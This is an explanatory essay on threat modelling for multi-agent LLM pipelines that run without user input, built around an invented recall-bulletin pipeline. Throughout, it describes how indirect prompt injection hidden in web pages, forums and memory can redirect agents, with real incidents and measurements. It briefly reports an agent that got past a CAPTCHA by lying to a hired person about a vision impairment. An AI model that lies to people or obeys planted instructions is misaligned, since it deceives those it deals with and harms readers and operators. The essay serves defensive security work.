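# Threat modelling for multi-agent LLM pipelines that take no user input

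## Pipelines without users and what threat modelling asks of them

A large language model is a program that continues text. An agent is a program in which such a model chooses some of the steps and can call tools to fetch web pages, query databases or send emails. A pipeline runs several agents in a fixed or partly fixed order, so that each works on the output of earlier ones. Some pipelines answer questions that customers type, while others run on a timer and gather material, process it and publish the result without any user input.

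A threat model is a structured account of what a system is, what can go wrong in it, what its owners do about that, and whether those measures are enough. Much of the published advice for language models starts with a user who may be trying to trick the model. Removing that user makes the system safer in some respects, but there are other ways to attack it.

### The recall bulletin

An invented example is a daily bulletin on product recalls. At 05:00 a scheduler with no model in it starts the Collector, which fetches 200 pages from regulators, news sites and forums. The Extractor turns those pages into records with fixed fields (product, maker, model number, hazard, remedy, date and source). The Analyst merges the day's records with a store of past ones and labels each recall as new, changed or repeated. The Writer drafts the bulletin from that merged list. The Checker compares the draft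 with the records but never opens the original pages, and the Publisher posts the result to a website, a feed and a mailing list. Nobody reads the bulletin before it goes out, so subscribers are the first people who could notice a mistake.

| Agent | Takes in | Hands on | Tools and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | List of sources | Text of 200 pages | Web fetcher with open outbound access; key to a paid news service |
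| Extractor | Page text | Records with fixed fields | None beyond the model |
| Analyst | Today's records and the store | Merged list; updates to the store | Read and write access to the store |
| Writer | Merged list and a style guide | Draft bulletin | None beyond the model |
| Checker | Draft and records | Approval or objections | Read access to the store |
| Publisher | Approved draft | Web page, feed entry, email | Website token, feed key, mailing-service key |

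All six also hold a key to the model provider, which charges by the amount of text. Security people call such accounts, keys and tokens non-human identities because a program acts under them rather than a person. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, warns that these identities may lack the oversight that comes with a user's session. For example, the Publisher's mailing key works at any hour for whoever holds it, whereas a person's login usually lapses when they go home.

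The Extractor reads everything written by strangers. The operator (the organisation that configures, runs and is responsible for the pipeline) has at least given it no direct access to the store or the mailing list, but the Extractor's output still reaches both.

### Instructions and data in one stream

To run the Extractor, the software appends a page's text to the operator's instructions and sends both to the model. The model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. A heading such as "page text begins here" is just more text in that sequence.

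SQL injection created a similar problem for databases. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program inserts it into its own command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database engine never executes a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models may have no equivalent fix. Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, or mark which passages are data, but both methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its own.

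Measurements support the diagnosis. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi et al., 2024) proposed a formal measure of how well a model separates the two, and a dataset for estimating it from the model's outputs. No model tested achieved high separation, and the usual remedies, careful prompting and further training, either helped little or made the model less useful. The tests used 2024 models answering single requests, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. But they point to a structural cause, which *ASIDE* (2025) addresses by changing the model's structure. An ordinary model turns a token into the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. *ASIDE* applies a fixed rotation to the numbers for data tokens, so the two differ from the model's first layer onward. This improved separation scores even without special safety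 training. An operator who rents a model through a provider's interface cannot make that change, and a better score still does not guarantee separation the way a parameterised query does.

Prompt injection exploits this single stream. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, divides it by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's own user, who overrides the developer's instructions through the model's input channel. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in a resource, such as a web page or a document, that the model later reads as data. NIST adds that the user is often the victim of the indirect kind. The recall bulletin pipeline has no user who could be the attacker or the victim, and the harm falls on the operator and the bulletin's readers.

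### What goes with the user, and what stays

"No user-facing input" here means that no one outside the operating organisation addresses the system directly, and that outside content reaches it only as data the system fetches or receives.

Removing the chat box removes direct injection by outsiders, but it also removes the user's session and permissions. OWASP's advice against confused deputies is to check whether the user who submitted a prompt has the authority for the action that follows, and the bulletin pipeline has no user to check. Each agent acts with the full permissions of its own standing credentials, whatever page it has just read. There is also no person who asked a question and reads the answer with some idea of what it should look like. Such a person is an unreliable safeguard, since NIST notes that injected distortions can be too subtle for an end user to spot, but they would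 still catch an obvious error, such as a bulletin announcing a recall of all bicycles.

NIST lists four attacker capabilities: query access (submitting requests to the model), resource control (altering what the model will read), control over training data, and control over the model itself. Removing the user removes query access but leaves the other three in place. Direct injection depends on query access, as do most attempts to extract the operator's instructions or to reconstruct the model by questioning it.

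Attackers still have a limited form of query access to a pipeline that takes no user input. Someone who plants text on a forum can read the next day's bulletin to see whether it worked. One attempt per page per day is much slower than using a chat box, and David C expects attackers to need practice, which gives a watchful operator failed tool calls to notice. But attackers may not have to practise on the target. NIST reports that some attacks developed on openly available models transfer to closed ones, and practising on their own machines leaves nothing in the operator's logs.

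The pipeline still takes in data from many sources. It reads fetched pages and feeds, as well as stored records, which mostly derive from pages fetched the day before. Its configuration (the prompts, the list of sources and the rules for what counts as a duplicate) comes from staff, or from anyone who gains access to the staff's files. Its models and software packages come from other organisations. The schedule also matters, because if the pipeline reads a page at 05:00, false content only has to be on the page at that time to enter the pipeline.

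### Where the definition strains

Suppose a company puts a form on its website and an agent sorts whatever arrives. There is no chat window, and the sender may never see a reply. Is that a pipeline without user-facing input?

When an operator publishes a form and an agent acts on the submissions, strangers can give the agent input. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes this arrangement in Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, where a feature called Web-to-Lead creates forms for outsiders such as conference attendees. In July 2025 the security firm Noma reported a flaw there that could have let attackers extract customer records. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw scored 9.4 on the standard ten-point severity scale and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

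A second case, involving the coding tool Cline, went beyond a demonstration. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort the problem reports that people file on its public GitHub page. The security researcher adnanthekhan points out in *Clinejection* that the agent ran with broad privileges and that anyone with a GitHub account could reach it. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, reportedly after using prompt injection against the agent's workflow as one step towards the publishing credentials (AI Incident Database, *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow*, 2026).

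The Hacker News calls the Salesforce attack indirect injection, and David C uses the same term for a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV. The term is reasonable because the text enters the prompt as data, but it describes only the route into the prompt. A system exposed only to indirect injection may still let strangers address it, in which case it does not meet the condition of having "no user-facing input". Someone filling in a form can choose when to submit it and send as many versions as the form accepts. If they receive a reply, they have something very close to query access.

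Whether readers' comments count as user input depends on where the Collector finds them. A pipeline that fetches a news article with comments underneath still takes no user input, because the commenters were writing to each other. But if the bulletin's own website has a comment section and the Collector reads it for leads, that section serves as an input form, and the pipeline no longer fits the definition.

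How to classify incoming email depends on what the mailbox is for. An address that invites tips from the public works like a web form. An address that exists to receive a regulator's notices is a data source, although anybody who learns the address can write to it. David C relays a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Operators who follow this rule have less need to classify mailboxes, because a model reading a stranger's email has only that stranger's privileges in either case.

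A pipeline that reads a feed anyone can post to still meets the definition of taking no user input, because it fetches the feed on its own schedule and nobody addresses it directly. Yet an attacker can get text into it with about as much effort as filling in a form, so replacing a chat box with an open feed changes the pipeline's architecture more than its exposure.

The word "outside" also leaves a gap in the definition. OWASP works through the example of an automated system for employees' expense claims, in which an attacker hides instructions in the submitted documents. The definition covers this system because claimants who work for the company are not outsiders, but a sensible threat model would still treat them as users.

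### Four questions

Threat modelling usually starts with four questions, which Adam Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners, adopts them with one small change. *What are we working on?* calls for a description that everybody involved can recognise. Engineers often answer with a data-flow diagram, but Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, insists that any picture will do if it answers the question, and the table above is one such answer. *What can go wrong?* is deliberately loose. It doesn't mention attackers, and people can answer it without first agreeing on what a "threat" is. The answer to *What are we going to do about it?* can be to fix the problem, accept the risk, pass it to someone else or drop the feature.

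The last question changes from Shostack's "Did we do a good job?" to the Manifesto's question about a "good enough" one. Shostack grants that the softer wording suits beginners but thinks it draws attention away from long-term results, such as fewer incidents and less rework. His version seems better suited to a pipeline that runs every morning on a changing web, because a threat model that was good enough in March describes the sources as they were then.

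Shostack also observes that every threat model takes somebody's perspective and works better when that perspective is stated. The threat model below takes the operator's. A subscriber would model the threats differently, and would not care about the mailing key until they received a fraudulent email.

### What is at stake, and who might want it

Accuracy is the most important asset because the bulletin has no other purpose. Omissions are as easy to make as false entries, and readers can't tell a missing entry from a product with no recall. Readers' safety comes next, since some will keep using a faulty heater if the bulletin doesn't list it. The credentials in the table are also assets, as are the subscribers' addresses, which the mailing key gives access to. The operator could lose money through model and news-service charges, or through a claim from a manufacturer whose safe product the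 bulletin called dangerous. The operator also risks its reputation every morning by sending the bulletin without checking it.

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. The most obvious one lies between the web and the Collector. A less obvious one lies between the Extractor and the Analyst. Both belong to the operator, but the text in a record may come from a stranger, even if its neat fields make it look like the operator's own data. The store adds a boundary between the run that writes a record and any later run that relies on it. Suppliers' models and packages cross another boundary when they enter the pipeline, as do staff edits to the configuration. The final boundary lies between the Publisher and readers who trust the operator's name.

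The first adversaries to consider are page authors, many of whom will never have heard of the bulletin. Someone who hides instructions in a page for any AI system that reads it can affect the bulletin by accident. Competitors have a narrower aim. A pushchair maker gains if the bulletin reports a rival's recall that never happened, and a few forum posts with no hidden instructions might be enough to cause this. This is content manipulation, where the model does its task correctly on false material. The maker of a recalled product would prefer that the bulletin leave the recall out. Fraudsters want the bulletin to include their link. "Claim your refund here" is a natural sentence in a recall notice, and NIST lists sending people to counterfeit login pages among the uses of indirect injection.

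A compromised supplier can reach further into the pipeline than any page author. OWASP lists models, libraries, tools and build environments among the things that can carry a compromise. NIST describes attackers who buy the web domains that training datasets point to and replace the content. The same method would work on a news site that has closed but is still on the Collector's list. The attacker most like a user is an employee who can edit the source list or the Writer's instructions, and so can change every future bulletin with one line.

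The Manifesto warns against focusing too much on adversaries, and much of what can go wrong in this system does not require one. A regulator redesigns its website, and the Extractor starts reading model numbers from the wrong column. A forum user makes an honest mistake. One source is down at 05:00, so the Collector returns 199 pages and the bulletin reports no new recalls from that country. The provider updates its model, and the Analyst merges similar products slightly more often. A model may also make something up. OWASP uses the term cascading hallucination for a false statement that memory or other agents then reinforce. Its catalogue lists this as an attack, but its example is an agent that misreads an irregular payment as legitimate, after which other agents act on the error. In this pipeline, an invented model number in Tuesday's records is in the store by Wednesday, and the Checker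 will find no discrepancy when it compares the draft with the records.

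## What the standard threat lists cover and where they assume a user

Security organisations have published lists of threats to AI systems that an operator can start from, along with methods for finding more. The lists overlap a good deal, and because some classify attacks while others classify weaknesses or consequences, the same incident can appear under several headings. Many of the definitions also involve a person talking to a model, so the recall bulletin's operator has to work out which entries still apply.

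### Seven lists and methods

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, is the oldest of the seven lists in common use. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, and an analyst checks each part of a system diagram for all six. None of them depends on a user. For instance, an attacker can spoof a regulator's website as well as a customer's login. OWASP points out that STRIDE grew out of traditional software flaws and needs extending for AI. For example, if somebody posts a false recall notice on a forum and the Collector fetches it, the page arrives exactly as its author wrote it, so this doesn't count as tampering.

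MAESTRO extends STRIDE to agents. It divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the surrounding ecosystem of agents, and the analyst looks for threats in each. OWASP suggests that practitioners consider MAESTRO but did not use it for its own catalogue, partly because formal methods can put off newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers threats unrelated to agents. A companion document, OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025), applies that catalogue to multi-agent systems.

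NIST's AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates direct from indirect prompt injection. The current edition dates from 2025, but OWASP's agentic catalogue still cites the 2023 one. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against systems containing AI. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary networks (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*). ATLAS is more useful for writing detection rules or reconstructing an incident than for a first look at a design. MITRE keeps revising it, so a threat model that cites ATLAS should record the version.

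OWASP maintains the other three lists:

- The Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks in software that uses a language model as a component. The current edition, according to OWASP (2026), dates from 3 August 2026.
- The agentic threats, T1 to T17, are an unranked catalogue, now at version 1.1 of December 2025. OWASP derived them from a reference design of an agent with its memory, tools and supporting services, drew on earlier taxonomies, and attached mitigations to each threat.
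- The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, ASI01 to ASI10, also appeared in December 2025 and ranks risks in systems where the model acts. Its entries include goal hijacking, memory and context poisoning, cascading failures and rogue agents, so it shares much of its content with the catalogue.

OWASP divides its two Top 10s by whether the model is a component or an actor. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, explains that a model counts as an actor once it has tools it can call, memory between sessions and the ability to cause effects downstream. By that test the Extractor and the Writer are components, while the Analyst (with its store) and the Publisher (with its keys) are actors. OWASP advises reading both lists, and the bulletin's operator needs to, because the Analyst stores whatever the Extractor gets wrong.

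### The 2026 list for language-model applications

Some press reports get the new ranking wrong, so it is worth checking a rank against OWASP's own document before citing it. ReversingLabs, for instance, swaps two entries, listing misinformation sixth and unbounded consumption seventh. The order below is the one Invicti, Respan (2026) and SC Media all report.

| 2026 number | Risk | 2025 number | An example in the bulletin |
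|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | LLM01 | Instructions in a fetched page change what an agent does |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | A key or a subscriber's address ends up in a log or a web request |
| LLM03 | Excessive agency | LLM06 | The Analyst can delete old records when it only needs to add new ones |
| LLM04 | Supply chain | LLM03 | A downloaded model or package is not what its supplier claims |
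| LLM05 | Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | False records enter the store |
| LLM06 | Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | Enormous pages run up the bill for the model |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | LLM09 | An invented model number reaches readers |
| LLM08 | Hidden context exposure | LLM07 | The Writer's instructions appear in the published text |
| LLM09 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | The Analyst's search for similar past records returns the wrong ones |
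| LLM10 | Improper output handling | LLM05 | The Publisher posts a draft that contains active web code |

LLM09 applies only if the Analyst looks up past records by similarity instead of matching on maker and model number. A similarity search turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves the texts whose embeddings are closest to that of the query.

The 2026 edition depends less on a user than earlier editions did. Respan, which sells testing tools for agents, summarises the prompt injection entry as covering input that need not come from a user, including retrieved pages, tool output and stored memory. OWASP called the 2023 version of the misinformation entry "Overreliance", which treated the problem as a person trusting an answer too much. The current entry covers any wrong output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's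 action. That wording fits a false record passing from the Extractor to the Analyst well, whereas the older title fits it badly.

Some entries still assume a user. Hidden context exposure concerns the extraction of instructions and other material that the application doesn't show to its users. In the bulletin, this covers everything the models read. No user can question the models, so the remaining risk is that an agent copies some of this material into the published text. For unbounded consumption, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security recommends budgets per user and per session in his comments to ReversingLabs. The bulletin has no users and one session a day, so its operator would have to set budgets per page and per run.

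OWASP's agentic threats cite the 2025 edition's numbers, several of which now refer to different risks. OWASP relates memory poisoning to LLM04, which was data and model poisoning in 2025 but is now supply chain. LLM03, cited for supply chain, is now excessive agency. LLM08, cited for vector weaknesses, is now hidden context exposure, and LLM09, cited for misinformation, is now vector weaknesses. Prompt injection is still LLM01. A threat model that cites these numbers should always include the year.

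### A vote checked against incidents

OWASP ranked the entries in earlier editions on practitioners' judgment alone, but for 2026 it also used incident data. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that his team gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The team built classifiers to sort the incidents, and 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to be sorted. The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

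In a release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity names excessive agency as the risk on which expert votes and incident data match most clearly. The two differed sharply on prompt injection and misinformation. Experts voted prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the top by incidents, though experts had voted it near the bottom.

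OWASP probably combined something finer than ranks, such as each risk's share of the votes, because a weighted average of the ranks might not have kept prompt injection first. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so it would score at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower score is better. According to Invicti, the vote and the incidents fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If both ranked it second, it would score 2 and take first place. With vote shares, a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low rank in the incidents.

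OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the reasoning that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. That could be true, but the low count doesn't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attacks were rare, unnoticed or unreported.

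Defence may not be the main cause. Security teams have also spent decades trying to stop leaks of sensitive data, yet such leaks are as common as the voters expected. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful attacks should be getting more frequent, unless the software around the models is stopping them. Invicti describes systems as mostly undefended against instructions hidden in images, audio and video, so a shortage of incidents there would need another explanation.

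The way people record incidents may explain more of the gap. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products that many organisations install, and a company that finds an injection in its own private pipeline has little reason to file an entry. The categories also overlap. Respan describes excessive agency as the weakness that allows damaging actions, whatever caused the model to misbehave. If a hidden instruction makes an agent delete files, the incident is both a prompt injection and a case of excessive agency. If the classifiers gave each incident only one label, they would have filed many injections under the resulting damage. Misinformation could be overrepresented, because anyone who reads a wrong answer can report it.

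None of these explanations means the bulletin's operator can worry less about injection. If defences are keeping the count down, the operator of a pipeline without them can't count on the same protection. If the labels miss some injections, the true number is higher than the count. The misinformation result is easier to apply, because a model can produce a wrong record without an attacker and no one reads the bulletin before it goes out.

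### The bulletin on OWASP's decision path

OWASP organises its agentic threats around six questions about a system. Each question leads to a group of threats, so an operator can skip the groups that don't apply. The table shows the answers for the bulletin and sorts the seventeen threats by subject.

| Question | Answer for the bulletin | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents plan their own steps? | Partly | T6 goal manipulation, T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviour, T8 untraceable actions |
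| Do they rely on stored memory? | Yes, past recalls | T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucination |
| Do they use tools? | Yes, four of the six | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T11 unexpected code execution, T17 supply chain compromise |
| Does the system authenticate anyone? | Only its own agents | T9 identity spoofing |
| Do people take part? | No | T10 overwhelmed reviewers, T15 human manipulation |
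| Are there several agents? | Yes, six | T12 poisoned communication, T13 rogue agents, T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems, T16 protocol abuse |

Only two threats do not apply, T10 because the bulletin has no reviewer and T11 because no agent writes or runs code. The others still apply at least in part, though often by a different route or with a different victim.

**Planning.** The scheduler fixes the order of the agents, so text on a web page can't make the pipeline publish before it checks. An agent may still have choices within its own step, such as which links the Collector follows. In one of OWASP's scenarios for goal manipulation, an attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and send unauthorised emails, which is impossible here. In another, a tool's output contains hidden instructions, as it would if the Collector fetched a hostile web page. In a third, an agent is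 trapped in endless self-analysis. The bulletin pipeline could get stuck this way if the operator lets the Writer keep redrafting until the Checker approves.

The catalogue defines misaligned behaviour in two ways. Its summary table describes agents that develop harmful strategies without malicious input, while the longer entry begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. The first definition deserves extra attention when there is no user, because the cause can lie entirely inside the pipeline. OWASP cites an agent that got past a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out) by hiring a person to solve it and claiming to have a vision impairment. The Collector will encounter CAPTCHAs on news sites, and its operator should decide in advance how it may respond.

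Untraceable actions are harder to investigate in a pipeline without users, because no session links an action to a request. The operator needs logs that connect each published sentence to its source page.

**Memory.** OWASP describes memory poisoning through direct prompt injection and through shared memory that lets some users affect others. The bulletin has no users who could do either, but its store is still exposed because the Analyst adds records derived from strangers' web pages. OWASP's closest scenario is a customer-service system in which an attacker corrupts the stored refund policy and other agents then rely on it.

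Some of the mitigations don't suit the bulletin either. OWASP recommends isolating sessions, which makes sense for a chatbot whose customers shouldn't see each other's data. The bulletin's sessions are its daily runs, and isolating them would defeat the purpose of the store, which is to carry information from one run to the next. Validating records before the Analyst saves them would still work, as would keeping snapshots so the operator can undo a bad update.

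Tool misuse applies in full because its definition includes an agent that reads manipulated data and then takes unintended actions within its authorised permissions. Privilege compromise applies slightly less. OWASP warns that agents can inherit excessive permissions from user sessions or service tokens, but the bulletin has only service tokens, so OWASP's advice to check the user's authority does not apply.

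The scheduler decides when the bulletin runs, so nobody can overload it with requests, but whoever publishes a web page can overload it with text. OWASP's limits on requests per agent session would do little about one enormous page. The operator should note why code execution is missing from the list, because it will belong there if an engineer lets the Extractor write its own scripts for parsing pages. Supply chain compromise applies unchanged, since it never involved a user.

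**Authentication.** Identity spoofing covers attackers who impersonate agents or users. With no users to impersonate, attackers target the agents' credentials. OWASP notes that someone who steals an agent's identity can bypass the agent's conversational interface and guardrails. The bulletin has no conversational interface, but someone with the Publisher's website token can still post a false recall without going through a model.

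The definition also doesn't cover impersonation of a source, which is neither an agent nor a user. For example, a fraudster could register a web address that looks like a regulator's and get it onto the Collector's source list. An analyst using STRIDE would probably catch this, since its spoofing category applies to anything with an identity.

**People.** The fifth question is the most likely to mislead the bulletin's operator. No person takes part in a run, so the operator would naturally answer no and skip both threats in the group. Skipping T10, in which an attacker overloads human reviewers, is reasonable unless the operator adds an approval step.

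T15, human manipulation, belongs in the threat model even though OWASP defines it for direct interactions, where a user's trust in an agent makes the user less sceptical. Subscribers never interact with an agent, and many may not know that agents wrote the bulletin, but they trust the operator's name. An attacker who gets a false refund link into the bulletin exploits that trust and reaches the whole mailing list at once, rather than one user in a conversation. OWASP suggests limiting an agent's ability to print links, which works as well for a newsletter as for a chatbot.

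OWASP recommends authenticating messages cryptographically to prevent poisoned communication between agents. This would stop an intruder from inserting a forged record between the Extractor and the Analyst, but it would not stop a false record that the Extractor produced from a false page, since the signature would be genuine.

The threat of rogue agents remains, including what OWASP calls "infectious backdoors", where one compromised agent spreads malicious logic to others. Human attacks on multi-agent systems rely partly on delegation, where one agent hands tasks and authority to another. The bulletin's agents run in a fixed order, so there is no delegation to exploit, but each agent still depends on the ones before it. Protocol abuse matters only if the operator connects the agents or their tools through a protocol such as MCP or A2A. OWASP's examples of protocol abuse include bypassing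 consent, but the bulletin has nobody present to give consent.

### What the lists leave out

Answering all of OWASP's questions can only find threats already on its list. In a response to a NIST request for information, Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure what is missing by scoring 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic work had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. Across the 16 frameworks, coverage was weakest for non-determinism (including the risk that a system's plans vary unpredictably between runs) and data leakage. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

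The list of 193 threats also has weaknesses. The team wrote a description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters and prompted a generative model to look for threats in each part. They organised the roughly 1,700 candidates it produced into 193 main threats. The abstract mentions validation by domain experts, but the method section describes an initial review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI. The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of single models, so frameworks written mainly for single models were likely to score badly.

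The percentages probably overstate coverage, too. The team scored each framework on a three-point scale for every threat, and the abstract gives 2 as the expected minimum average. The scale almost certainly runs from 1 to 3, because on a scale from 0 to 2 that minimum would require a perfect score on every threat. If the team calculated coverage by dividing the average score by three, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. OWASP's 65.3% would then mean an average score of 1.96, which is 48% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top.

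That reading would also explain the abstract's odd claim that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. The claim is hard to reconcile with 65.3% overall, but it makes sense if a majority means an average of at least 2. The correction doesn't change the order of the frameworks, so OWASP still leads on this measure, but its coverage is about half rather than two thirds.

The comparison also assumes human reviewers, which the bulletin doesn't have. Its category on agents and their tools gives a lot of space to threats involving approval screens, such as tired reviewers clicking "Approve All" or a risky request going through automatically because nobody answered before a deadline. A framework gets credit for covering these threats, but that credit means little to an operator with no approval screen, so the best framework for supervised agents may not be the best one for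 the bulletin.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists ten kinds of threat as missing from OWASP's multi-agent guide and seven as partly covered. Some involve a planning agent that assigns tasks, such as a planner that overrides a verifier's objections. The bulletin has no planner, but several of the other threats fit it well.

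A security filter that removes suspicious text from messages can also remove context that a later agent needs. If the operator put such a filter in front of the Extractor, it might delete a sentence saying that a recall covers only heaters sold before March, and the bulletin would then warn the owners of every heater of that model. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe an agent whose confident language biases a verifier into approving faulty output, and the Writer's polished prose could have the same effect on the Checker. They also describe agents that learn to include particular keywords because an evaluation script checks for them. An engineer who tuned the Writer's prompt until the Checker approved its output could accidentally produce the same result.

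One of the partly covered threats is the "Telephone Game", in which a task changes slightly each time one agent passes it to the next, without any attack. In the bulletin, a regulator's notice that a company is investigating a fault might become a "possible recall" in the Extractor's record and a "recall" in the Writer's draft. The Checker might catch the second change but not the first.

At least one of the gaps is narrower than it looks. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt write that OWASP treats hallucinations as isolated events and leaves out their spread between agents. That may be a fair description of the guide alone, but the guide builds on the agentic catalogue, where T5 covers this spread. The threats that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt add also rest on different evidence from the 2026 LLM list. Their approach, which they call anticipatory security, considers what is possible as well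 as what people have observed, and they illustrate each threat with a scenario rather than a count of incidents. This has some merit for a pipeline that few people watch, because an error that nobody notices will never appear in an incident database.

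## Instructions hidden in the content a pipeline gathers

Suppose a fraudster wants the recall bulletin to send its readers to a fake refund page. They can't message any of the six agents, but they can post in a forum thread about a recalled heater, and the Collector reads that forum every morning. If they use the post to ask any AI reading it to give their link as the remedy, the post is an indirect prompt injection.

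### From a web page to a record

The attack takes four steps. Someone places text on a page, the pipeline retrieves it, a model treats it as an instruction, and this changes the model's output or use of tools. The attack can fail at any step.

The text is easy to place, and visitors to the page usually can't see it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed instructions of this kind, found by searching 1.2 billion web pages and two search engines that index internet-connected servers. About 87% were invisible to human visitors. Roughly half were in response headers, the technical information a web server sends before a page. The table lists the usual hiding places and whether text in them would get past the bulletin's Collector, which passes on only the text of each page.

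| Where the text sits | Why visitors miss it | Does it reach the Extractor? |
|---|---|---|
| Response headers | Browsers don't display them | No |
| Comments in the page's code | Browsers don't display them | Not if the Collector discards comments |
| Metadata and structured data for search engines | Browsers don't display them | Only if the Collector keeps them, for instance to get a recall's date |
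| Page text that is tiny, transparent, off-screen or the same colour as the background | It is on the page, but nobody can see it | Yes, with simple text extraction |
| Ordinary text in a footer or a long thread | Few people read that far | Yes |
| Text that a script adds after the page loads | The script can put it off-screen | Only if the Collector runs scripts |
| Images | The text can be too faint to notice | Only if the pipeline reads images |

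Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* adds Word documents to the list, which would matter if a regulator published its notices as attachments. Attackers can also use several places at once. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a single page with 24 injection attempts in different forms.

The format in which the pipeline retrieves a page also affects how often models follow hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML. This is probably because the HTML shows that a passage was hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence.

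HTML is less of an improvement than these figures suggest. 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model. A snapshot of the page as a browser would render it had the same 1.1% compliance but only 3.5% errors. The plain-text figure may also be too low, because text extraction removes headers and so probably kept some of the 100 instructions from reaching the models. Since the bulletin's Extractor receives plain text, its operator should consider switching to snapshots.

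Once gathered text is in the prompt, the model may mistake it for an instruction from the operator. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions they studied told the model to abandon its task and do something else. On plain text, small models obeyed 8.0% of the time, and the other groups of models between 2.4% and 3.4%.

Most of those instructions were written for any AI that happened to read the page. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested one hidden instruction against one email summariser in a laboratory, and it worked every time. The summariser had no safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about a defended system. But it shows that an attacker who knows the target can do better than 3.9%.

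The effect of a hidden instruction depends on what the misled agent can do. The Extractor has no tools, so at worst it can produce a bad record or no record. A missing record is harder to notice than a strange one, because the Checker only compares the draft with the records it receives. The Collector can fetch any address on the web, so an instruction could send it somewhere the operator never intended. *AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) describes a site that lures AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Without a time limit, the Collector could still be waiting for such a page when the bulletin is due.

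### What researchers found on the open web in 2026

Several teams have searched for these instructions, and most of what they found was crude or harmless. Google scanned Common Crawl, a public archive that takes in two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each passage fitted the page around it, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests from site owners for AI summaries to include extra context, self-promotion by businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number of the instructions were written to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners.

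Google also repeated the scan on several versions of the archive, and the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its post doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The archive leaves out most social media, along with sites that require a login or block crawlers, but it includes blogs and forums, so it is a reasonable match for what the Collector reads.

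Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the archive's October 2025 edition for 3,963 phrases and validated the matches, partly by hand. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. The true number is higher, since the search would miss instructions in images, in most other languages, in unfamiliar wording or on sites that show them only to AI agents.

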